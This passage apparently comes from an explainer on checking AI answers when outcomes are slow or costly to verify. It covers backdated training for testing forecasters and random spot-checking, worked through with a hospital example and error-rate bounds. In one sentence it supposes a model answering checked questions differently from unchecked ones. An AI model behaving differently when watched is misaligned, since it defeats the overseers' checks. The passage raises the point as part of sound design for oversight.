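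Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful, since developers will have replaced a model many times before anyone can score its forecast for 2050. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before some past date, to test forecasting methods on later events the models can't know about. A model trained on text up to 1985 could predict which pension funds would be solvent in 2025, and researchers could score it at once. This would test a way of building forecasters rather than the model the trustees use today. The 1985 model would also have less digitised text to learn from, and a method that would have worked for those forty years may not work for the next forty.

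### Spot checks on a random sample

When checking is possible but takes a lot of work, an operator can check a random sample, as the teaching assistant does with students' grades in Gao and colleagues' scheme. Suppose a hospital's staff ask a model 10,000 questions a year. A specialist with enough time could check the answers to about 8,000 of them, such as whether two drugs interact. The other 2,000 are questions like whether another round of treatment is worth the suffering it would cause. The hospital picks 60 of the 8,000 at random, and specialists find that all 60 answers are right.

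If the model's error rate on such questions is e, the chance of 60 right answers in a row is (1 − e)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. This means that a model with a higher error rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 5%. That probability would also depend on how good the hospital thought the model was before the test.

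After n checks without an error, the limit is about 3/n, so the hospital would need about 300 error-free checks to lower it to 1%. If the specialists had found one wrong answer among the 60, the limit would have been about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the specialists notice every error. If they notice only half, the limit roughly doubles, to 9.7%. The hospital also has to choose the sample at random, because the easiest answers to check may be the ones the model is most likely to get right. It should draw the sample only after the model has answered, so that the model can't treat the checked questions differently. It should repeat the check with a new sample when the developer releases a new version of the model.

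Even if the hospital does all this, the result applies only to the 8,000 questions it sampled from. At the 5% limit, the model would be wrong on about 390 of them. It could also be wrong on all of the other 2,000, which would make its error rate for the whole year about 24%. Checking more of the 8,000 would lower the 390, but it would reveal nothing about the 2,000 unless the hospital had some other reason to think the model answers both kinds of question equally well.
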